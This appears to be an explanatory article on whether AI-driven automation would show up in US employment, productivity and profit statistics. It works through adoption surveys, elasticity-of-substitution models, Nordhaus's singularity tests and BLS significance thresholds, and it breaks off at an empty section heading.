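# Labour-market signals of advanced AI: would large-scale automation be visible in employment and profit data?

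## What would it mean for automation to show up in economic statistics?

Economic statistics are governments' regular measurements of work, production and income. In the United States, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publishes figures on jobs and unemployment every month, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) publishes gross domestic product (GDP), the country's total output, every quarter. If artificial intelligence took over a large part of the work that people now do for pay, whether it showed up in these figures would depend on what happens between a machine becoming able to do some piece of work and a statistical agency publishing a different number.

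*Automation* is a machine doing a task that a person was paid to do. *Augmentation* is a machine helping a person do a task. *Displacement* is the loss of a job because a machine does the work, including a job that an employer would otherwise have offered. Most jobs are bundles of tasks, so a firm may automate a third of what its staff do and displace nobody.

To guess where AI might displace workers, researchers give each occupation an *AI exposure* score. Theoretical exposure measures how many of the occupation's tasks AI could do, usually based on the task lists in O*NET, a Labor Department database. Observed exposure measures how many of those tasks AI is already doing. *Measuring the Economic Effects of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a summary of a session the American Economic Association held with 40 economists and other experts, includes a well-known set of theoretical scores by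 Eloundou and colleagues. On those scores, about 80% of US workers could have at least a tenth of their tasks affected by language models, and 19% could have at least half affected. "Affected" includes tasks that AI helps workers do as well as tasks it automates, so a job with a high score won't necessarily disappear.

### From a capability to a published number

AI changes an employment figure only if an AI system can do some piece of work, firms use it, and it takes over tasks from people. Employers must then change how many people they keep or hire, and a survey or administrative record must register the difference.

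*What is really happening to jobs?*, a brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, describes a large call centre that gave its agents a generative AI assistant. Productivity rose by 15% overall. Novices and less-skilled agents resolved 30% more issues per hour, while the most skilled agents saw no productivity gain and the quality of their answers fell slightly.

That is a real capability, but it helped agents who were still taking the calls. A firm that wants to run without agents needs a system that can also deal with a caller who disputes a refund, and a system that handles most calls well may still be unable to do that. Even if the system can, the firm may leave it unused or try it on one product line for a year. SIEPR cites a McKinsey survey in which most businesses had not gone beyond experiments and pilots.

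Once the system is in use, the firm may have it draft replies that agents check and send, which is augmentation. Augmentation seems to be the usual arrangement. In a survey that ran from November 2025 to January 2026, 66% of the firms using AI used it only to augment tasks (*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a 2026 Census Bureau working paper).

Suppose instead that the system closes a third of the tickets by itself. Employment might still not change, because the firm could answer faster, take on more customers or move agents into sales. In a Census Bureau survey in the winter of 2023–24, more than three quarters of businesses using AI said it had replaced a small number of tasks their employees used to do, but, according to the AEA summary, few reported any change in employment.

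Finally, surveys and studies may fail to record automation that has occurred. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau regularly asked businesses whether they used AI "in producing goods or services". Participants in the AEA session pointed out that this wording could miss the automation of functions such as customer service. A shoe retailer with a fully automated help desk could truthfully have answered no. If the retailer had previously bought its support from a contractor in Manila, the lost jobs would never have been in the US figures. Studies inside firms fill some of the gap, but they cover only companies that agree to share data. The AEA summary warns that if companies that cut jobs after adopting AI tend to refuse, the published research will understate displacement.

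Employment figures may stay flat because a firm never adopted an AI system, or adopted it and kept its workers, in which case the figures are correct. They may also be flat but wrong because jobs were lost and not counted, and an outside observer couldn't tell the difference.

### Detection, attribution and timeliness

People who ask whether automation would be "visible" may have any of three things in mind.

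One meaning is *detection*, where the change is large enough to distinguish from the ordinary ups and downs of the series. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs economists estimated in June 2026 that AI was holding employment back by about 11,000 jobs a month in the industries it affects. In the jobs report of 4 December 2026, the BLS lowered its earlier estimates for September and October by a combined 78,000. Even if Goldman's estimate is exactly right, an effect of 11,000 jobs would be hard to pick out of the national total in any one month. It could still be clear in a narrower group, such as young customer service agents. SIEPR likewise notes that aggregate data may hide pockets of disruption.

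*Attribution*, or knowing that AI caused the change, is a separate matter. Nobody seriously disputes that hiring in AI-exposed occupations fell markedly around 2022. But the Federal Reserve began raising interest rates sharply in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, and technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic. Both would have reduced hiring in the same occupations. SIEPR therefore treats the cause as an open question, though it finds an AI effect more plausible from 2024 on, when the models were better and more firms used them.

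The official series are poorly suited to answering such questions. Household surveys record people's occupations but little about their employers, while business surveys record the employer but generally omit occupations. A drop in the number of service agents and the adoption of an AI system at the firms that employed them are therefore usually recorded in different datasets. The classifications don't help either, since according to the AEA summary, only one industry code in the 2022 scheme refers to AI, and no occupation code in the 2018 scheme does.

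The evidence must also be *timely*, meaning that it arrives early enough for someone to act on it. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that one could see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics. The gains became measurable in the late 1990s, after firms had bought the software, retrained their workers and reorganised. Publication adds a further delay. The Census Bureau's short business survey comes out about a month after collection, whereas its much richer Annual Business Survey takes a year or more. The AEA summary favours waiting for the richer data, on the grounds that the main economic effects will take years to appear. That is surely right for an accurate history of AI's effects, but less obviously right for a government that wants retraining places ready before a wave of displacement. The value of waiting depends on the pace of change. SIEPR contrasts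 a transformation over three years with one over twenty, and data that arrive after eighteen months would be of little use in the faster case.

### What the official series count

A hypothetical firm employs 100 customer service agents, each paid $60,000 a year. It installs an AI system for routine calls. Over the next year 30 agents quit for other jobs, as happens in call centres, and the firm replaces none of them. It has cut 30 jobs without laying anyone off. The table lists the main US series and what each would show.

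| Series | What it counts | Usual delay | What the firm's change looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household survey (Current Population Survey) | People in work, people looking for work, and people doing neither | Under a month | No change, if the people it would have hired find other work |
| Payroll survey (Current Employment Statistics) | Jobs on employers' payrolls, by industry | Under a month | 30 fewer jobs |
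| Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey | Vacancies, hires, quits and layoffs | About five weeks | 30 quits, no hires, no layoffs |
| Unemployment insurance claims | People filing for benefits | Under a week | Nothing |
| GDP | Value added across the economy | About a month after the quarter | Almost nothing at first |
| Productivity | Output per hour worked | About five weeks after the quarter | A rise |
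| Corporate profits | Companies' earnings from current production | Two to three months after the quarter | A rise, unless the firm cuts its prices |

The household survey counts people and the payroll survey counts jobs, so someone with two jobs appears once in the first and twice in the second. Self-employed people appear only in the household survey. That survey also defines unemployment more narrowly than people do in everyday speech. To count as unemployed, a person must have no work, be available for it and, unless awaiting recall from a layoff, have looked for it in the past four weeks. A graduate who would have joined the invented firm but goes back to university instead is outside the labour force, so she does not raise the unemployment rate. Benefit claims are the quickest of the series but the least informative here, since people who quit usually cannot claim and people who were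 not hired have no lost job to claim for.

The last three rows of the table use *value added*, which is the value of a firm's output minus what it buys from other firms. GDP is the sum of value added across the economy. Suppose the firm sells $10 million of services a year and buys $2 million of inputs. Its value added is $8 million, of which $6 million goes to the agents. The *labour share* is the part of income that goes to workers. It is normally calculated for a whole country, but for this firm it is 75%. The remaining 25% goes to the owners and is called the *capital share*.

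After the change, 70 agents cost $4.2 million and the AI subscription costs, say, $300,000. Sales are the same as before. Value added falls to $7.7 million, the labour share drops to about 55%, and the owners' part grows from $2 million to $3.5 million. The firm handles the same calls with 30% fewer hours of work, so its output per hour rises by about 43%. GDP hardly moves, because customers buy the same service at the same price and the AI supplier gains roughly the $300,000 of value added that the firm loses. GDP grows if the people the firm no longer needs produce something elsewhere. The rise in profit is not certain, because where competition is strong the firm will have to pass its savings on as lower prices. According to the AEA summary, the degree of competition is expected to be central to how AI's gains divide between companies and their customers.

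In this small case, automation barely changes the headline figures (unemployment, new benefit claims and GDP growth). It shows most clearly in one industry's payrolls and in the split of income between workers and owners.

### How much AI is in use at work

AI can show up in economic statistics only if somebody is using it, so adoption limits the size of any effect. The main official measure of adoption is the U.S. Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which samples about 1.2 million businesses in six panels. Each panel reports every 12 weeks, so new results come out every two weeks (*Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release*, 2026). According to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultant's tabulation of the Census series, 25.0% of businesses in the survey for the two weeks to 1 November 2026 had used AI in some business function, up from 17.3%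 a year earlier. Lichtenberg reports that 28.2% expected to be using it within six months, and also puts computing and publishing firms above 60%.

Changes in the survey's wording make longer comparisons difficult. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) traces the series from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025, and then to about 18% when the Bureau began to ask about use in any business function instead of in producing goods and services. Nearly half of that 18% came from the new question. The Bureau changed the wording again on 19 October 2026, after an executive order told federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the revised question, which asks businesses whether they use "Super Intelligence or SI" and adds that the former name was AI. The measured share dipped from 24.6% to 24.2% and then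 recovered. *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that the share of businesses unsure whether they use it rose to 13.9%, though no one has established that the new name is the reason.

A count of firms also gives a corner shop the same weight as a bank. In Willison's averages for early October 2026, 40.7% of businesses with 250 or more employees used AI, compared with 21% to 24% of those with fewer than 50. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, weighting firms by employment raises the rate of AI use for the winter of 2025–26 from 18% to 32%.

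Surveys of workers give higher numbers, which depend heavily on what counts as use. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* tracker found in August 2026 that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week and 16% every day. Forty-nine per cent said their organisation had integrated AI, so many workplaces have tools that much of the staff seldom use. In May, only 14% of employees in organisations with AI strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done there.

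Other estimates are higher still. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses were paying for an AI product by September, but the figure comes from customers of the expense-management company Ramp, who lean towards technology firms. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries and found that 69% of their firms used AI. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* attributes most of the disagreement between estimates to measurement. All of the surveys probably miss some AI use too, because workers may not know that their specialised software contains AI, as the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington think tank, points out (EIG, 2026).

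Hours are more useful than headcounts for judging what the economic totals could show. Nordqvist (2026) reports in *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* that 45.2% of employed adults in a national tracker used generative AI for work in May 2026, but that it accounted for 6.3% of all work hours and saved time equal to 2.2% of all work hours. If workers had turned every saved hour into extra output, output per hour would be about 2.2% higher than without the technology. Spread over the three and a half years since ChatGPT appeared, that is a little over 0.6 percentage points of growth a year, and less if workers used some of the saved time for breaks. The estimate covers only the AI that workers use themselves. Survey respondents could not report the hours saved by a system that answers calls without an employee's involvement.

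## Which economic totals would have to change if machines replaced most human work?

If machines did most of the work people are now paid to do, output per hour worked would have to rise, because each unit of output would take fewer hours of human work. Most other totals, including employment, wages and the labour share, could rise or fall, depending on how well machines can replace people in the remaining tasks and on what customers do with the money they save.

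### Why automation can raise or lower the demand for workers

Economists who study automation usually treat production as a list of tasks, some done by people and others by machines. When a machine takes over a task, the firm no longer needs people for it. This *displacement effect* lowers the demand for labour, but two other effects raise it. First, the product gets cheaper, so customers buy more of it or spend the savings elsewhere, and people have to do the parts of the extra work that machines can't. Second, firms invent new tasks, which people may do better than machines, at least at first.

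Suppose an accountancy practice spends ten hours of staff time on each tax return, and software takes over four of them at almost no cost. If staff time is the only expense and the practice passes on the whole saving, its price falls by 40%. The effect on total staff hours then depends on how many clients the lower price attracts. If the number of clients stays the same, hours also fall by 40%. If it rises by two thirds, hours don't change, and if it doubles, the practice has to hire.

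New tasks are harder to quantify. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, William Nordhaus (2017) discusses a model by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo in which automation races against the invention of new, more complex tasks. By the time AI can do all of today's tasks, there will be new ones. Nordhaus doubts that people could stay ahead indefinitely, because a sufficiently capable machine could itself automate new tasks, perhaps faster than people invent them.

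An average wage can also hide opposite changes for different groups. In the nineteenth century, people who could add several columns of figures at once were in high demand until mechanical calculators replaced them. In a version of Nordhaus's model where machines are perfect substitutes for unskilled workers, those workers' wages fall along with the price of machines while skilled wages rise. He points out that AI could just as well lower skilled wages and raise unskilled ones.

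Economists who accept the task view can disagree widely about what AI will do. In 2024 Acemoglu, and separately Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, forecast AI's effect on total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra labour and capital don't explain. According to the MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, they used the same formula but reached very different answers because their assumptions differed. *AI Productivity and Labor* (2026) traces the sharpest disagreements in this literature to the share of tasks AI can do, the speed of adoption and the investment that adoption requires.

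### The elasticity of substitution

The *elasticity of substitution*, written σ, measures how easily firms can replace one input with another. If machines become 1% cheaper relative to labour, firms use about σ% more machines per worker. Machines' share of total costs therefore grows as they get cheaper if σ is above one, and shrinks if σ is below one.

A standard formula for output with two inputs, the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) production function, is

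$$Y = \left[\alpha K^{\rho} + (1-\alpha)L^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}$$

Here Y is output, L is labour, and K is effective machine capital, meaning the number of machines times what each can do. The weight α sets how much machines matter at the start. If markets are competitive, so that each input earns what its last unit adds to output, income divides like this:

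$$\frac{\text{capital share}}{\text{labour share}} = \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\left(\frac{K}{L}\right)^{\rho}$$

Suppose K and L both start at 1 and α is one third, so that capital starts with a third of income and the ratio of capital income to labour income is 0.5. Effective machine capital then rises 100-fold while labour stays the same. If σ = 1.25, ρ is 0.2 and the ratio is multiplied by 100^0.2, or about 2.51. It rises to 1.26, which gives capital about 56% of income. If σ = 0.5, ρ is −1, the ratio falls to 0.005, and capital's share drops to about 0.5%.

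| Elasticity σ | Capital share afterwards | Output | Average wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5% | 1.5 times as high | 2.2 times as high |
| 1 | 33% | 4.6 times as high | 4.6 times as high |
| 1.25 | 56% | 7.7 times as high | 5.1 times as high |

In the first row, nearly all the income goes to labour even though machines are a hundred times more abundant. At σ = 0.5, machines are useful mainly alongside people, and people are now the scarce input, so an extra machine adds very little. Output in this row can never rise by more than half, however good the machines become.

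If the change were spread over twenty years, output would grow by about 2% a year in the first row and nearly 11% a year in the last. The first rate would look like ordinary growth. An economist who expected automation to raise the capital share would also see that share fall, and might conclude that machines were becoming less important.

Wages rise in every row because the formula keeps everyone employed and gives them more machines to work with. It leaves out the displacement effect, in which machines take over human tasks. Representing that effect requires raising α as well. If α rose from a third to a half while K and L stayed at 1, output would be unchanged and wages would fall by a quarter. Whether pay rises or falls depends on the balance between the added machines and the higher α, so neither rising nor falling wages would be a reliable sign of automation.

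The available estimates of σ don't rule out any of the three rows. Nordhaus's 2017 review finds that the elasticity between capital and labour in the US economy is close to one, and that the data cannot reliably distinguish it from one. For information capital (computers, software and similar assets), he finds signs of a higher value, though perhaps not for computing equipment since 2000. *Failed Singularity Model*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias about an earlier version of his paper, puts the best estimates for capital and labour below one.

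### Bottlenecks

A low elasticity means that some tasks limit how much the others can add to output. Suppose a product takes ten tasks of an hour each, and AI takes over nine of them. Output per hour of human work rises tenfold, and the tenth task accounts for the whole labour cost. If AI then becomes a hundred times faster at its nine tasks, output hardly changes.

The same thing can happen to a whole economy. Nordhaus imagines one that makes only information and handicrafts. Productivity grows quickly in information and slowly in handicrafts, so information gets steadily cheaper. If customers can't easily replace one with the other, they spend a growing share of their money on handicrafts, and overall growth slows towards the handicraft rate. This is the *Baumol effect*, which the economist William Baumol described in the 1960s. Applied to AI, it means that tasks still done by people would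 take a growing share of spending, even though machines did most of the work.

Farming is the usual example of an industry whose share of the economy shrank as it mechanised. Epoch AI, a research group, notes that agriculture made up most of GDP in many pre-industrial societies and is now 1% to 2% of US GDP. The British textile industry, by contrast, expanded during the Industrial Revolution because powered looms made cloth so cheap. For Epoch, the main question about AI is which of these two patterns it will produce.

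Nordhaus looked for the effect in US consumer spending since 1929, using data on 89 categories of goods and services. Products whose prices fell fastest tended to take a slightly smaller share of spending, as happened with farming. But this slowed growth by only about 0.1 percentage points a year. Internet services, telecommunications and related products were an exception as a group, since their prices fell while their share of spending rose.

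### What if AI could do all remote work?

Epoch AI has estimated how much these elasticities matter if AI can do every task that a person could do from home with a computer and an internet connection. It used OpenAI's GPT-4o to sort the tasks in the O*NET database, and the model classed 34% of them as remote. These tasks are spread thinly across occupations, and only about 13% of occupations had all five of their most important tasks classed as remote.

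The calculation again uses the CES formula, with remote and in-person work as the two inputs. It assumes that AI multiplies the remote input by 100 to 1,000 and that half of the displaced remote workers move to in-person tasks. US GDP roughly doubles if the elasticity of substitution is 0.5 and grows more than tenfold if it is 10. If the change took a decade, growth would average over 7% a year in the first case and over 25% in the second.

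The lower figure depends heavily on the assumption that displaced workers move to in-person work. At an elasticity of 0.5, if none of them did, the formula would cap the gain at about 50% no matter how many digital workers there were. The rest of the doubling comes from former office staff taking jobs such as caring for patients or building houses. If many of them stayed out of work, GDP would grow less and unemployment would be much easier to see.

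Epoch's author considers an elasticity of 0.5 unrealistically low, chiefly because of evidence from the pandemic. About a third of US workers switched to remote work in 2020, yet GDP fell by only 9.2% between the end of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020, and people leaving work altogether may explain much of that drop. Fitting the formula to this period gives an elasticity of 12.9, which the author says to take "with a huge grain of salt".

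That seems right, because the pandemic tested whether people could do their existing tasks from home. A lawyer working at her kitchen table shows that people can do legal work from almost anywhere, but not that an economy with far more legal work could manage with too few nurses. Epoch acknowledges a version of this problem, that the share of tasks people can do remotely may be larger than it looks, but argues that the economic effect would still be very large because AI would then have more tasks to take over.

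A second line of evidence is the elasticity of substitution between skilled and unskilled labour. Epoch cites a review of 682 estimates, most of them between 1 and 3. Correcting for publication bias may put the true value near 4. These estimates come from economies where the mix of workers changed by ordinary amounts. Applying them to a 1,000-fold increase in one input is a long extrapolation, and a few tasks that hardly matter today could become the bottleneck. This evidence is best read as showing that the same technical achievement could raise GDP by half or multiply it by ten.

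### Nordhaus's six tests

In 2015 Nordhaus used this kind of model to ask whether the US economy was approaching an *economic singularity*, a point after which growth keeps accelerating because machines increasingly produce more and better machines. He took the singularity to begin when growth passes 20% a year.

Nordhaus (2015), the first version of the paper, includes a simulation in which the number of workers is constant, machines improve by 10% a year and the elasticity of substitution is 1.25. The capital share rises slowly for decades, and after about 70 years growth becomes explosive. Growth passes 20% a year at around the time capital's share of income passes 80%. Wages also grow explosively, even as labour's share falls towards zero, because output grows faster than that share shrinks.

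The 2017 revision draws six tests from the model:

1. Is the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour above one? If it isn't, better machines eventually stop mattering to growth. Nordhaus called the evidence ambiguous.
2. Is productivity growth rising? This is the model's main prediction, although plenty of other things could cause it. Growth in US total factor productivity peaked in the 1950s and averaged only 1.0% a year from 2000 to 2014, so the result was negative.
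3. Is the capital share rising? It should move towards 100% as machines take over production. It had been gaining close to half a percentage point a year since 2000, so this test was positive. At that pace it would reach 80% around 2100.
4. Is the stock of capital growing ever faster relative to output? As machines improve and get cheaper, they should pile up. The US ratio had drifted down since 1960, which made this test negative.
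5. Is information capital a rising share of all capital? It should eventually make up nearly the whole stock. The share was rising, but so slowly that Nordhaus put the threshold more than a century away.
6. Are the statistics hiding a productivity boom? If businesses' computers and software were improving faster than official figures record, the missing improvement should appear as higher productivity in the industries that use them. He found no broad rise of that kind.

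The 2015 version lacked the first and last of these as separate tests. Instead, it tested whether the prices of capital goods were falling at an accelerating rate and whether wages were growing faster. Neither was happening. Real hourly pay in private business had grown by 2.6% a year in the 1990s and by 1.5% a year from 2000 to 2013. The wage test counts slow wage growth as evidence against automation, although many people would expect automation to lower pay. This makes sense in a model where everyone stays employed and machines make them more productive, but the test would be a poor guide to an economy where machines mainly displaced workers.

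Nordhaus concluded in 2015 that the singularity was not near. He reached the same conclusion in Nordhaus (2021), published in the *American Economic Journal: Macroeconomics*, though he called it tentative. In the 2021 introduction, he added that the tests "can give early warning signs" of a singularity. The negative results are good evidence that one had not begun. The projected dates are much weaker evidence because they come from extending past trends in a straight line. Nordhaus called such projection of the capital share "a primitive exercise", and in his model the trends would bend upwards.

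### Stanford's scoreboard

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) examines twelve current US data series for signs of "transformation", by which the lab means a change at least as large as the Industrial Revolution that happens in far less time.

The lab kept three of Nordhaus's tests: productivity growth, the capital share and the share of information capital. It dropped the elasticity of substitution because timely, consistent estimates are hard to produce, and unrecorded productivity because there are no regular figures for it. It also dropped the capital–output ratio because it considers the direction of change ambiguous. The ratio may rise at first, as firms accumulate machines before those machines raise output much, and fall later as each machine produces more.

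The least familiar addition is the *network-adjusted capital share*, the share of a product's price that goes to owners of capital across its whole supply chain. When someone buys a phone, part of the price pays the manufacturer's workers, part goes to its owners, and part goes to suppliers, who also have workers and owners. The measure counts what all these owners receive. A value of 100% would mean that machines made the product and all its inputs without any human labour.

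To score a series, the lab fits a straight-line trend to the years up to 2019, usually starting in 1997, and measures how far the series normally strays from it. It then simulates thousands of paths to estimate, in effect, where the series would be now if it had stopped trending in 2010 and only fluctuated. An actual value, averaged over a year, counts as strong evidence of transformation if it is at or above the 95th percentile of those simulations. A value from the 80th to the 95th percentile counts as mild evidence, one at or below the 20th counts as contradictory evidence, and anything between the 20th and 80th is neutral.

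| Indicator | Reading, 1 July 2026 | What the series is doing |
|---|---|---|
| Output growth | Neutral | Near its historical average |
| Total factor productivity growth | Neutral | No break from recent levels |
| Labour productivity growth | Neutral | No break from recent levels |
| Ten-year real interest rate | Mild | High, but not far outside its past range |
| Capital share | Strong | Continuing its long rise |
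| Network-adjusted capital share, electronics | Neutral | Flat or falling slightly |
| Highest network-adjusted capital share in any sector | Neutral | Flat, and below its earlier peak |
| Information processing equipment, share of business equipment | Mild | Back to its level in the early 2000s |
| Software, share of software and R&D | Mild | Rising since the pandemic |
| Software and R&D, share of business fixed assets | Strong | Continuing its long rise |
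| Growth in primary energy consumption | Neutral | Near its historical average |
| Growth in electricity generation | Mild | Slightly above its historical average |

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) reports that a month earlier, seven indicators were neutral, three mild and two strong. The count changed because the real interest rate moved from neutral to mild. The lab sees no decisive evidence of transformation.

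The comparison assumes that each trend went flat in 2010, so a series can score as "strong" just by rising as it did before. The lab chose this baseline deliberately because it considers a persistent trend to be evidence in itself. But both strong readings are continuations of old trends, and Nordhaus had recorded the rise in the capital share years before ChatGPT. He also warned that housing or measurement error might account for much of that rise. The reading is consistent with automation but is little help in judging whether AI has added to the rise.

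The neutral readings are more informative. If machines replaced most human work, output and productivity would have to grow faster, and neither has clearly done so. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), says that even the recent improvement in US productivity probably reflects causes that predate the spread of generative AI. Electronics, where one might expect machines to start building machines, shows no move away from human labour.

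### Would these signs come too late?

The lab says it prefers direct measures of economic impact to leading indicators, which are more speculative. But output, productivity and the capital share change after firms have put machines to work, so much of the automation would already have happened by the time these measures gave a clear signal. Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, gives reasons to expect a further lag: bottleneck tasks hold back the gains, and measured productivity often falls at first when firms reorganise around a new technology.

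A deeper version of the objection also applies to Nordhaus's extrapolations, because his simulation holds constant the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour (σ). He accepts that the real elasticity can change over time, and it should change as machines become able to do more. In Nordhaus's example, an aircraft that goes from two pilots to one doubles its output per pilot, while going from one to none raises it without limit. Figures collected while every plane still had a pilot would be little help in predicting the effect of the second step. If most production now resembles the one-pilot plane, with people still essential somewhere, then σ is effectively below one and better machines tend to push the capital share down. The share would start to rise only when machines could do the last essential tasks, so earlier data would contain no upward trend to extrapolate.

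In an earlier version of its page, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab said that it follows many indicators to avoid relying too heavily on any one, and that even together they are "not necessarily proof" of explosive growth to come. Tracking many indicators is a good way to reduce the risk of a false alarm. Rising house prices could raise the capital share, and a hot summer could raise electricity use, but unrelated causes would be very unlikely to push up nearly all twelve series at once.

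This only partly solves the problem of delay, because several indicators can lag at the same time. However, the twelve indicators do not all lag equally. Companies have to buy computers and secure electricity before AI systems can do any work, so information equipment and electricity generation should move before output does. Both now show mild evidence, but they would look much the same if companies were building data centres for customers who never arrived.

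## How many jobs must disappear before official surveys notice?

Job losses should appear in official figures sooner than a rise in productivity or in the capital share, because the BLS surveys households and employers every month. But both surveys use samples, so a small enough loss is indistinguishable from sampling error. Calculating the smallest detectable loss takes mostly multiplication, plus some assumptions about what people do after they lose work.

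### The arithmetic of detection

Suppose AI displaces 100,000 people a month, and each looks for work for three months before finding a job. By the third month, three groups are searching at once, so 300,000 more people are unemployed. BLS's *The Employment Situation* (2026), the jobs report for November, puts the labour force (everyone working or looking for work) at 170.5 million and the number of unemployed people at 6.9 million. Another 300,000 would raise the unemployment rate by about 0.18 percentage points, from 4.0% to 4.2%.

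In general, if N people are displaced each month, a share s of them look for work, and each search takes D months, then

$$\text{extra unemployed} = N \times s \times D$$

The unemployment rate stops rising once this total is reached. In the fourth month another 100,000 people start searching, but the first 100,000 start new jobs. Steady displacement therefore raises the rate once, and the rate then stays flat while the displacement continues.

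Three months is a fair guess at D. In October 2026, about 2.2 million of the 7.1 million unemployed had been out of work for less than five weeks (BLS, *The Employment Situation*, October 2026). If people keep becoming unemployed at that pace and the total holds steady, the average spell lasts about 16 weeks, or somewhat less, since some people find work within five weeks. Workers whose whole occupation is shrinking might well take longer. If they took six months, the rise would double to 0.35 points.

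The BLS publishes the smallest change it treats as statistically significant at a 90% confidence level. If nothing had really changed, sampling error would produce a change that large about one time in ten. In the BLS's *Statistical summary table* for October 2026, the threshold for the number of unemployed people was 369,000 over one month (0.21 percentage points on the unemployment rate) and 430,000 over three months (0.25 points). The hypothetical displacement adds 100,000 unemployed people in one month and 300,000 in three, so it falls below both thresholds.

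AI would have to displace about 143,000 people a month to reach the three-month threshold of 430,000. Even then, the rise would pass the test only about half the time, because sampling error is as likely to lower the estimate as to raise it. For a four-in-five chance of passing, AI would have to displace about 217,000 people a month.

The payroll survey has a much larger sample, but its margin of error for a monthly change in jobs is about 122,000. Ordinary turnover is even larger than that. BLS's *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026) reports that in September employers hired 5.4 million people and laid off or discharged 1.6 million, while 3.4 million quit. An extra 100,000 layoffs would raise the layoff and discharge total by about 6%. If employers instead left 100,000 vacancies unfilled, hires would fall by less than 2%.

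A lasting 0.18-point increase in unemployment could become clear over many months, even if a single comparison missed it, provided nothing else moved the rate. The St. Louis Fed's *Understanding Statistical Significance in Monthly Unemployment Data* describes changes that emerged this way, such as the rise that began after July 2023 and continued through 2024. But other factors do move the rate, which fell from 4.5% to 4.0% in the year to November 2026, nearly three times the hypothetical increase. From March to October it stayed between 4.1% and 4.3%, which the BLS called a narrow range, and an extra 0.18 points would have fitted inside it.

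### If half of them stop looking

If half of the displaced people leave the labour force immediately and stay out, only 50,000 a month start searching for work. Over three months, unemployment rises by 150,000 and the unemployment rate by about 0.09 percentage points. The three-month threshold is almost three times that rise in the rate.

The people who leave the labour force do accumulate, reaching 600,000 after a year. Another 150,000 are searching for work, so employment is 750,000 lower than it would have been. The household survey might still not detect a fall of that size. In BLS's *Statistical summary table* for November 2025, a change over twelve months had to reach 1.08 million for the labour force and 1.13 million for employment to be statistically significant. AI could therefore displace 1.2 million people in a year without producing a significant change in unemployment, employment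 or the size of the labour force.

The November 2026 report shows how hard it is to interpret changes of this size. Unemployment fell by 200,000, but employment rose by only 22,000 and the labour force shrank by 178,000. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, says unemployment fell for "what economists call the wrong reason", meaning that people had dropped out of the labour force. He also quotes an economist who called the report "awesomely strong". Both may be reading too much into it, since a one-month change in the labour force had to reach 673,000 in October to be significant. Rainey adds that the labour force shrank by a million over the year. That is closer to the threshold, but the survey's population estimates are updated annually, and the update within that period can change the count without anybody leaving work.

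Smaller series can be more sensitive. The BLS counts *discouraged workers*, people who want a job and have looked for one in the past year but have stopped because they believe there are none. There were only 328,000 in November, so a three-month change needs to reach only about 119,000 to be detectable. If the 50,000 people leaving each month all searched briefly and then gave up for this reason, the count would pass that threshold within three months. Someone who retired without looking for another job would not be counted.

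### Routes around the unemployment rate

The formula's weakest assumption is the share s, because people can lose work, or never get it, without being unemployed in the official sense.

A lost job may never have been advertised. SIEPR notes that human resources executives see AI's effects more in merged roles and avoided hiring than in layoffs. A graduate who would otherwise have been hired may keep searching, and the household survey then counts her as an unemployed new entrant. There were 778,000 unemployed new entrants in October. If she takes a job in a shop instead, the survey counts her as employed.

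Early retirement and longer study both take people out of the labour force. In survey data, a 61-year-old translator who draws his pension two years early looks like any other retiree, and a student who stays on for a master's degree because nobody is hiring looks like any other student. Enough such decisions would lower the *participation rate*, the share of people aged 16 and over who are in the labour force. The rate was 61.8% in November and has changed little since January. An ageing population also lowers it, so a fall would not show how many people had retired because of AI.

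Displaced workers may also take worse-paid jobs. Surveys count as employed anyone who does any paid work in the survey week, so a designer who becomes a courier is employed before and after. The change might show up faintly in pay data. If one worker in a hundred, or about 1.6 million people, went from average pay to half of it, average pay would fall by 0.5%. Pay is currently growing by 3.0% a year, so two months of ordinary growth would offset the fall.

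The same rule makes lost hours hard to detect. The BLS counts people who work part time because their hours were cut or they couldn't find full-time work, and there were 4.5 million of them in November. But the series is volatile. It rose by 339,000 in October, just above the 333,000 needed for significance, so anyone looking for signs of AI in that month's figure would have found a statistically significant one. The next month, the series fell by 384,000, which erased the increase.

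Freelancers are even harder to track. Only the household survey includes them, and it still counts a copywriter who has lost four of her five clients as employed if she did an hour's work for the fifth. *Federal Statistics* (2026), a Government Accountability Office review of the jobs report, cites three studies finding that the household questionnaire mismeasures informal and gig work, partly because people don't always report it. The studies suggest that the effect on total employment may be limited, though researchers disagree about the size of the error.

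Finally, the lost jobs may be at contractors abroad, which US employment data exclude. Ending a contract with an overseas call centre may be easier than laying off staff at home. If companies automated outsourced work first, the earliest large losses would not appear in the US data.

These routes multiply the number of people AI would have to displace before unemployment changed significantly. If only a quarter of the displaced people searched for work, AI would have to displace about 573,000 people a month to reach the three-month threshold.

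### Weaknesses in the data

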